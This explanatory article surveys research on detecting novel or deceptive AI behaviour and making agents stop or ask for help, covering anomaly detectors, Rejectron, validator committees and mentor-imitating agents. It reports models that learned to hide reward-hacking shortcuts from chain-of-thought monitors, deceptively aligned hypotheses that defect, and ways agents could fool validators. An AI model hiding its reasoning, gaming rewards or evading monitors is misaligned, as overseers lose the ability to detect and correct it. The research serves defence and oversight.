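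In some uses, an operator can tolerate false alarms from harmless novelty. If the purpose is to catch deceptive behaviour, a person can review each flagged case and approve the harmless ones. The amount of review then depends on how often harmless novelty occurs. Xu argued that false alarms should be rare as long as new cases come from the same source as the training data, because a million trusted examples would probably include any process that occurs more than about once in a million cases.

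That is true of any single process, but rare processes add up. Suppose 100,000 harmless processes each occur once in a million cases, so that together they account for 10% of all cases. After a million examples, about 37% of these processes would still not have appeared, so roughly 3.7% of new cases would raise a false alarm. At that rate, false alarms can far outnumber genuine ones, as the earlier arithmetic on alarms showed.

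Xu also replied that a new situation doesn't always require a new process. A model that has learned to add will use the same procedure on numbers larger than any it has seen, and a model that writes news can report an unexpected coup the same way it reports other events. Only a switch to a different procedure, such as making the story up, should raise an alarm.

Filan objected that someone learning chess after other board games is reasoning in the same way only in a very general sense. An agent that always waits for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing, in an equally general sense, on the day it finds one. So a description of the process has to be broad enough to include harmless learning but narrow enough to exclude betrayal, and neither ARC nor anyone else has shown how to find that level of generality.

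Christiano's most promising answer uses a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of the cameras. If a clever defence succeeds, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe, which is also why they agree in the trusted data. If a thief tampers with both, the readings still look normal, but the diamond's safety no longer explains why they agree. A detector could therefore ignore how the diamond was kept safe and check only whether the sensors agree because it is safe. ARC had set this idea aside until it had a better theory of explanations.

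### When two processes can't be told apart

Even a perfect explanation would be of little use if no efficient test could tell which process produced a particular output. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the problem with a test for prime numbers. To test a number n, pick a smaller number a and check whether:

aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n

Every prime passes. For n = 7 and a = 2, for example, 2⁷ is 128, which leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. Most other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

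Someone who knew only this test might assume that any number that passes is prime. If they then searched for a passing number with some property that is rare among primes, they could easily end up with a Carmichael number. Likewise, a model's internal calculations might be the same for a safe diamond and for skilful tampering. An operator who searched for plans that the model predicts will go well could end up choosing the tampering, and reading the model's internals wouldn't reveal it.

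Better tests can efficiently separate primes from Carmichael numbers, which weakens the example. ARC knew of no case where two clearly different processes produced the same result and no efficient test could tell them apart. But people used the simple test for many years before finding better ones, and training might likewise produce a model with only the simple version. ARC guessed there was about a 20% chance of a true theorem strong enough to rule the problem out. The later proof about obfuscated programs adds to the doubt, although it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such programs.

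If the two processes can't be told apart, other methods fail for the same reason, including training a model to answer honestly when asked about tampering. ARC's main fallback is to add and strengthen sensors until tampering is harder than doing the task properly. The sensors need only hold up well enough for investigators to notice afterwards that something is wrong, which is easier than preventing all interference. ARC is uneasy about relying on this, because safety would then depend on the defenders staying stronger than the most capable AI systems.

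### When nobody can find the explanation

The procedure needs an explanation to start, but in 2022 ARC had no satisfactory definition of an explanation and no way to find one for a large model. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible by any method, including his own.

He gave three reasons for continuing. Only the first is a reason to expect success, while the other two are reasons why failure would be informative. First, researchers could try to identify the features a model uses and work backwards from them to its behaviour. Second, in the known cases where this fails, other ways of finding out what the model knows would probably fail too, because training couldn't teach a model to report honestly even with correct labels. Third, if finding explanations were the only remaining obstacle, a vague problem about knowledge would have become a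 precise one about algorithms.

The distance measures avoid the problem by not requiring an explanation, but they only rank inputs by how unusual the activations are. The original proposal was attractive because a sufficient explanation would identify which processes the trusted data can account for. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but need substantial improvement before high-stakes use.

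### What happens when developers train on the signal

A developer with a working detector will be tempted to use it in training, penalizing the model whenever the detector raises an alarm. The model can then avoid the penalty by behaving better or by behaving the same way without setting off the detector.

Google saw the second outcome in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good grade without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent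 Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

Meanwhile, features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This makes the penalty the most likely cause, although one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

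By the silence inequality, this kind of penalty can make silence much more attractive. In the earlier example, with D = 10 and K = 30, silence was the better choice if the chance of discovery was below 25%. A penalty of 5 for admitting the problem raises that limit to 37.5%, because silence is then 15 better than admission if nobody discovers the problem and only 25 worse if somebody does.

OpenAI had reported similar behaviour in 2025 in *CoT Monitoring*. According to thezvi's summary in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, models under enough pressure of this kind learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning while continuing to take shortcuts. This matters because *CoT Monitoring* also found that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught shortcuts much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

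Models can learn to hide internal signals, but the activations that a mechanistic detector reads might still be harder to change than written reasoning, because the model produces that reasoning as text.

The damage can also outlast the training run. Redwood Research, a safety research organization, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic has made a similar mistake more than once. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) Redwood warns that investigators could then mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident because the reasoning looks innocent. Later models that learn from the affected model's reasoning could pick up the same habit. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on the reasoning being readable, so the mistakes weakened the company's stated case for safety less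 than they might have.

### Keeping some detectors out of training

Developers can avoid this by never training on certain detectors and using them only to check the finished model or monitor it in use. Dragan and Popa cite the accident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues more broadly that developers lose the ability to see what a model is doing when they train on the signal that shows it, and recommends training only on the final output.

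Developers who avoid training a model against a detector give up a potentially useful training signal. If the detector finds a fault that ordinary graders miss, the most direct repair is to train the model until the detector stops finding it. Without that option, a developer has to find the cause and correct it another way, such as by changing the training tasks, which may take longer or fail. Christiano's suggestion of retraining on flagged cases is a compromise. The model learns from the correct answer rather than the detector's score, but the detector still chooses the cases, so repeated rounds could gradually favour a model that it doesn't flag.

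Developers can also train against a detector without noticing. Suppose a flawed training method always produces a bad model, and a detector misses 10% of bad models. If the developers discard each model the detector flags and train another, and the misses are independent, the chance that a bad model gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developers have selected for models that the detector misses, even though they never used its score in training. To avoid this, they have to limit the number of attempts or change the method when the detector flags a model.

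A detector that developers keep in reserve is also of little use if it measures nearly the same thing as one they train on. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two mostly succeeded and failed together. The correlation between the Mahalanobis distance and an attribution measure was only 0.60. A model that learned to escape one distance measure might well escape the other, so a different kind of detector would be a better reserve, although nobody tested this under training pressure. The attribution measures were also usually less accurate than the activation measures, and simply combining the two kinds didn't improve detection.

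## Stopping when trained models disagree

Developers can also detect novelty without a novelty score, by training several models on the same data and letting the agent act only where they agree. Models that fit the data should give the same answer in familiar situations, where the training data determines what to do, but they can differ in new ones. In CoinRun, for example, "run right" and "go to the coin" fit the original levels equally well, but they give different moves once the coin is somewhere else. A validator is a second model that also fits the training data, and the agent abstains when the validator disagrees with the first model.

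Many models can fit the same data, and nobody can consult them all. The design therefore depends on how the developers choose the validators.

### An interval on a line

Suppose a machine is safe to run only between two unknown temperatures, and the training data consists of temperatures labelled safe or unsafe. If 20, 25 and 30 degrees are labelled safe and 5 and 45 are labelled unsafe, every interval that fits the data includes 20 to 30 and excludes everything below 5 and above 45. These intervals disagree only between 5 and 20 degrees and between 30 and 45. A system that abstains in these two gaps makes no errors, and more data narrows them.

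Requiring every model that fits the training data to agree doesn't work if all the training temperatures were unsafe. The safe interval could then lie between any two neighbouring training temperatures, so some fitting models would classify any new temperature as safe and others as unsafe. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that a system following this rule may abstain on every input, even if nothing has changed since training.

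The system can do better if it sees in advance the inputs it will have to label. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the operator will tolerate 50 errors. If 80 inputs fall between two neighbouring training temperatures, labelling them all unsafe could cause 80 errors, because a safe interval might lie there. The system therefore abstains in that gap and in any other that holds more than 50 inputs, and labels everything else unsafe. A safe interval that contains no training temperature must lie inside a single gap, so the system makes at most 50 errors.

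Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a general method. They call the source of the training data P and the source of the test inputs Q, which can be anything at all. A learner achieves PQ learning if, given enough data, it meets this condition with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of P's inputs it rejects + share of Q's inputs it accepts and labels wrongly ≤ ε

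Their algorithm, Rejectron, receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It has four steps:

1. Train a model h on the labelled examples.
2. Search for another model that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. Reject every input on which the two models disagree, then repeat the search.
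4. When the search finds no such model, use h to label whatever remains.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so with ε = 5% there are fewer than 20 rounds. The search is an ordinary training run on an artificial data set. The training examples keep h's labels and are weighted heavily, while the remaining test inputs get the opposite labels.

The true rule also fits the training data, so if h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the search could have found the true rule and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example. Since it builds its rejection rule from only a few models, the rule is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source as the training data.

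### What the guarantee covers

With n training examples and n test inputs, the error rate on the batch and the rejection rate on inputs from the training source each stay, with probability at least 1 − δ, below:

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is and equals 2 for intervals on a line. The limit is about 7.6% with n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, and about 0.9% with a million examples of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can in general do better than order √(d/n). When training and test inputs come from the same source, ordinary learning achieves a rate of roughly d/n, which shrinks much faster.

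The guarantee holds against an adversary who knows the true rule, the training data, the trained model and the algorithm. This adversary can replace any number of test inputs with anything, whereas the hardened image detectors withstand only changes up to a small limit. The only restriction is that the adversary must submit the whole batch before Rejectron decides what to reject.

The guarantee also requires the true rule to belong to the chosen class of models and stay the same after training. If the best available model is wrong on a share η of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined error and rejection rate below the order of √η, which is around 10% when η = 1%.

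No method can guarantee that it will accept most test inputs, because sometimes it should reject nearly all of them. The share it rejects is at most the share it would reject from the training source plus the total variation distance between the training and test sources. This distance is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the robot trained on parcels of 10 to 20 kg that now receives parcels of 18 to 28 kg, the distance is 0.8, so it could reject up to 80% of the new parcels plus the small share it would reject from the training source.

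Kalai and Kanade get a better rate by putting a price on abstention. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c, their method chooses where to abstain so as to minimize the worst total cost over all models that fit the training data. The average cost per input is then at most:

c · (total variation distance) + (2d/n) · log₂ 3n

With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.8, d = 2 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.086, and nearly all of it comes from abstentions. But the operator has to state how many abstentions are as bad as one error, which is hard when the error is a disaster.

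### Why the batch is necessary

Suppose the trained model makes one rare mistake close to the training data. It hardly matters on familiar inputs, but an adversary who finds it can submit the same input ten thousand times. Each copy looks ordinary by itself, so only the repetition is suspicious. A detector that fixed its rejection rule in advance would have to accept the copies, unless it also rejected every other small region where the model might be wrong.

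Goldwasser and colleagues tried such an attack on a classifier of handwritten lower-case letters, filling the test set with copies of inputs that the classifier got wrong. In a second test, they mixed in capital letters. A simple version of their method that uses no labels kept accuracy high in both tests, and most of the letters it rejected were copies or capitals.

Rejectron's need for a batch is a serious obstacle for an agent that has to act immediately. A content filter can label images right away and run Rejectron overnight to find the ones it should not have trusted, but a surgical robot can't wait until later to correct its decisions. The guarantee also limits only the share of errors, not their severity. At 7.6%, a batch of 10,000 may contain 760 errors, and nothing prevents the adversary from making those the most harmful.

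### Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent's actions affect what it meets next, so one wrong action can lead to a long series of unfamiliar situations. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts Rejectron to this problem. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns from records of what an expert saw and did in the training environment. It also needs records of what the same expert saw in the new environment, but not of what the expert did there. Dashcam footage from a new city, for instance, shows where good drivers went without showing how they moved the steering wheel.

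The algorithm picks a base policy and a set of validators, each of which reproduces all the demonstrations. The agent follows the base policy, but before each action it compares that action with the validators' choices and stops at the first disagreement.

The agent does no worse than the expert as long as it does what the expert would have done, so it only has to stop before it first departs from the expert's behaviour. The algorithm can't determine which of the policies that fit the data is the expert's, so it chooses validators that would rarely stop the agent too late whichever one it is. Goel and colleagues proved that sets of about 1/ρ validators are enough to keep the share of recorded trajectories with late stops below ρ on average, however long the task is.

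With m demonstrations and n trajectories from the new environment, two limits hold with probability at least 1 − δ, leaving out a small computational error:

share of training-environment runs in which the agent stops ≤ Z/m

extra cost over the expert before stopping ≤ C · (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

C is the largest possible cost of a run, and η sets the trade-off between the two limits. Z grows with the number of validators and with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. For a million candidate policies, η = 0.02 and δ = 5%, Z is about 9,700. With a million demonstrations and a million trajectories, the agent stops in at most 1% of training-environment runs, and its extra cost is at most 6.9% of C. Meeting these limits may require 700 validators.

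Two policies that choose actions at random may differ only slightly at each step. For such policies, SeqRejectron adds up the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between them, and stops when the total exceeds a limit. If the base policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at every step and a validator gives each 0.5, each step adds about 0.005. With a limit of 0.1, the agent stops at the twentieth step.

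In their experiments, Goel and colleagues used only 30 demonstrations and committees of three validators, so the guarantees don't apply. They trained the agent in one version of a simulated task, then tested it in an altered version with an expert who took over whenever it stopped. The table shows how much of the gap between the unaided agent and the expert these takeovers closed.

| Task | Change | Gap closed | Runs stopped in the original version |
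|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor strength cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

Much of this improvement comes from the expert finishing every run in which the agent stops. But the agent also stopped at the right times, since handing over randomly chosen runs in the original version did much worse for the same number of interruptions.

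Choosing the validators carefully made a clear difference only on the pendulum task. When the agent was allowed to stop in 5% of original runs, SeqRejectron left 0.2% of the gap open, compared with 27% for validators picked at random from the same pool. On the other four tasks, random validators did about as well.

The method helped little when the change didn't lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. It closed 11–14% of the gap when the walker faced wind or a milder loss of motor strength, and none of it after a single shove at the start, because the situations that followed resembled those in training.

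SeqRejectron needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, and these may not exist before the agent gets there. Its guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same once the developers have chosen the validators. An opponent who studies the agent and then changes tactics, as KataGo's attackers did, creates a new environment that the recordings don't cover.

### Learning from a mentor

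An agent that can ask for help doesn't need recordings in advance. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an agent that imitates a mentor and asks the mentor to choose the action whenever its models of the mentor disagree too much. The environment never restarts, so the agent has to learn while its actions have real consequences.

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives the probability of every action the mentor might take. It weights the hypotheses by how well they have predicted the mentor so far. A hypothesis counts as a leading one if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses that rank at least as high, itself included. The agent then takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it, and asks with whatever probability is left over:

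P(agent takes action a) = min over leading hypotheses of P(a)

P(agent asks) = 1 − sum of these minimums

Suppose three leading hypotheses give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and action B the rest. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives it. That is 0.1 for both actions, so the agent acts with probability 0.2 and asks the mentor with probability 0.8. If the mentor keeps choosing A, the third hypothesis loses weight until it drops out of the leading group. The minimums are then 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, and the agent asks with probability 0.1.

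This rule also protects against a hypothesis that has goals of its own, much like a deceptively aligned agent. Such a hypothesis could predict the mentor perfectly for years to gain weight, then predict a harmful action at a time it chooses. But if the true model of the mentor is among the leading hypotheses and gives that action a probability of zero, the minimum is zero and the agent won't take it. The agent asks the mentor instead, and the answer counts against the hypothesis that predicted the harmful action.

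A defecting hypothesis can still slightly influence choices the mentor might make anyway. If the mentor picks A or B with equal probability and the hypothesis assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.4 and asks the mentor with probability 0.1. Counting the mentor's answers, A happens 55% of the time instead of 50%. Only one such choice in ten leads to a question, but over many choices the mentor's answers provide evidence against the hypothesis.

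Cohen and colleagues tested a small version in a simulated travel agency, where an agent with about half a million hypotheses learned which restaurants to recommend to three demanding clients. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the agent asked an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

### Averages and minimums in new situations

Developers of language models commonly use a different safeguard, which penalizes a model during reinforcement learning for straying from an earlier model trained only to predict text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this safeguard is weakest in new situations. An ideal predictor averages over its hypotheses and has to remain uncertain about what people would do in circumstances it has never seen. An agent with a harmful aim can exploit that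 uncertainty.

Suppose hypotheses with 98% of the weight assign probability 0 to a trusted person taking a harmful action in a new situation, and the remaining 2% assign it probability 1. The weighted average is 0.02. An agent that always takes the action then incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.02), or about 3.9, under the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large enough reward outweighs that penalty. Under the minimum rule, the probability is zero and the penalty is infinite, provided that the leading hypotheses include one that rules the action out.

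"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" proves that after an unprecedented event, an agent can pursue nearly the highest possible reward at a penalty that depends mainly on how simple the event and the goal are to describe. More training data raises the penalty only very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. The paper also reports some evidence of the same weakness in a language model trained by reinforcement learning, though the model's behaviour was bad rather than catastrophic. It proposes replacing the ordinary predictor with the imitator that asks for help.

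### Objections to the imitator

Cohen also presented the imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, which is a discussion site for safety research. AI safety researchers Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy discussed the imitator's weaknesses in the replies.

The proof assumes that the agent's list includes the true model of the mentor from the start. Real people don't match any computer model exactly, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often can't be met. The threshold α must also be well below the true model's starting weight, w, which nobody knows, because the chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading group is at most α/w. In the travel agency, with α = 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, this is about five in a billion.

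The bound on questions grows with 1/α³, so making α ten times smaller makes the bound a thousand times larger. For the travel agency, the bound is around 10⁵⁰, although the agent asked only about 487 questions. Strictly, the bound limits the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, so the agent may keep asking forever, but less and less often.

Christiano described a case in which an agent would have to ask an enormous number of questions. Suppose there are N hypotheses, one true and the others bad, and N important decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis wrongly predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic. The agent can't tell these false warnings from the one true warning, so it has to ask about every decision. Cohen agreed with the conclusion but thought the case unrealistic,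 because he expected each early question to rule out a large share of the hypotheses.

Kosoy sketched a version for two actions that asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the combined starting weight of all the bad hypotheses and δ is the weight of the true one. If ε is 10% and δ is 0.1%, it asks on the order of a hundred questions. Christiano thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method hopeless. A ratio that large only requires a bad hypothesis to be 100 bits shorter to describe than the true one, and the models may be a trillion bits long. Cohen expected bad hypotheses to be longer, because each has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to defect. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of the parts it computes. Neither side has evidence from real models, so the number of questions needed in practice is unknown.

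The remaining problem is computation. Cohen and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that the imitator is intractable without approximations, and that they lacked the tools to test it. Ordinary training produces one network rather than a ranked list of hypotheses. Kosoy suggested training many networks from different random starting points. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process probably behave very similarly, and Christiano added that running many models for every decision might take too much computation.

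Cohen himself thinks the danger is small. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival, including the argument from deceptive alignment. If they are right, the imitator's protection against defecting hypotheses guards against an unlikely problem, though its questions would still help when it simply lacks knowledge.

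### When a mistake is final

A low average error rate isn't enough if one mistake can be catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run by multiplying the chances at each step. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

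Their proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the others and is wrong half the time, so its chance of surviving the run is about one in 77,000. Asking once in every section would prevent this, but the agent would then fail in the same way on a version of the problem with more sections.

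The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is learnable in the standard sense. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the pattern by occasionally asking the mentor what to do. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the algorithm proposes. As the planned run gets longer, both the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

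*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn a high reward in an environment where some actions can't be undone. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's without resets.

These results describe very long runs, and convergence is slow when each situation has many features. With n features, the 2025 bound on questions grows with the number of steps T roughly as:

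T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

For a million steps, this is about 32,000 questions (3% of steps) with one feature and about 530,000 (53%) with ten. These figures leave out constant factors, which could make them larger or smaller.

The guarantee also relies on a working novelty detector. The agent has to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones, in a representation where similar inputs carry similar risks. A 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be about as dangerous as a 3 mm spot. If an adversary crafts an input whose representation is close to a familiar one, or if the representation leaves out the coin, the agent won't ask. The theory shows how to use a reliable measure of distance safely, but developers have to supply that measure.

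### Validators that share a blind spot

Disagreement reveals a mistake only if at least one validator doesn't repeat it. Suppose each of three validators repeats 60% of the base model's mistakes. If they do so independently, all three repeat the same 22% of mistakes, and the agent stops for the other 78%. But suppose half of the mistakes come from a blind spot that all three share, and each validator independently repeats 20% of the rest. Each still repeats 60% overall, but all three now repeat just over half of the mistakes. Adding more validators with the same blind spot can't bring this below half.

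Goel and colleagues observed this problem. On BipedalWalker, validators made by retraining copies of the base policy on resampled demonstrations closed only 16% of the gap, while validators trained to disagree with the base policy on recordings from the altered task closed 51%. In one setting of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training situation. The copies learned only that action, so they never disagreed and the agent never stopped.

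Research on language models suggests the same. The coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested in 2026 could barely tell their own copies' good repairs from bad ones, so a copy of a model is a poor validator of that model's work. Using another company's model may not be enough either, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from other companies shared Mythos 5's habit of giving invalid reasons for treating people as simulated. A validator with this habit would accept such reasons from an agent when it should reject them. These experiments didn't test committees of models, so they don't show how often all the members would fail together.

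Rejectron avoids blind spots in theory because it searches for a model that fits the data but disagrees. Developers can imitate this by training validators to disagree on inputs from the new situation while still fitting the old data. In CoinRun, a validator trained this way might learn to go to the coin, but only if developers have pictures of the altered levels to train it on and its network can represent the coin. A very flexible network can also learn to disagree almost anywhere, so the agent would stop in nearly every new situation, even harmless ones.

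If the base model and the validators share a misaligned goal, they may defect together. The true model of the mentor prevents this in Cohen's proof, but a committee of trained networks might not contain anything equivalent. Adding more networks from the same training process gives little protection against a goal that the process tends to produce.

### Who decides whether to ask

In all of these designs, the models supply only actions or probabilities, and fixed code outside the models compares these outputs and decides whether to stop. An agent with a reason to stay silent therefore can't avoid asking a question by claiming to be confident, as it could if it were merely told to ask when unsure.

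The agent can still influence the comparison if it controls what the validators see. Validators that read the agent's notes could accept its false description of the situation, as the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning did. A mentor could make the same mistake if the agent writes the question. Validators and mentors therefore need observations that the agent hasn't selected or summarized.

If the agent can run commands directly, the code that compares the answers can't stop it. The operator has to make agreement a condition for carrying out an action, for instance by giving a robot's controller a command only after the validators have approved it. The agent then stops if a validator breaks or doesn't answer, whereas with an ordinary alarm it carries on if the detector breaks or someone suppresses its signal. Someone who wants the agent to carry on has to produce a false agreement, which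 is harder than silencing an alarm as long as the validators run on separate systems.

The same default makes it easy to shut the agent down. An adversary who alters every input can make Rejectron reject all of them. If the adversary alters 30% of a batch of 10,000, the earlier limit of 7.6% still applies to the unaltered inputs, so the system rejects at most 37.6% of the batch. It can keep handling most of the familiar cases during an attack, but an operator who depends on the altered ones needs another way to handle them.

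Stopping isn't always safe. In one version of Space Invaders, handing over to the expert late led to worse results than letting the agent continue. Kosoy assumes in her sketch that asking never makes a safe plan dangerous, but she says people should question this. Christiano raised the possibility that many AI systems could meet the same new situation and all stop at once, with too few people to take over. The operator therefore has to choose a fallback before deployment that the agent can carry out without help and start early enough, such as pulling a car over while the driver can still see the road.
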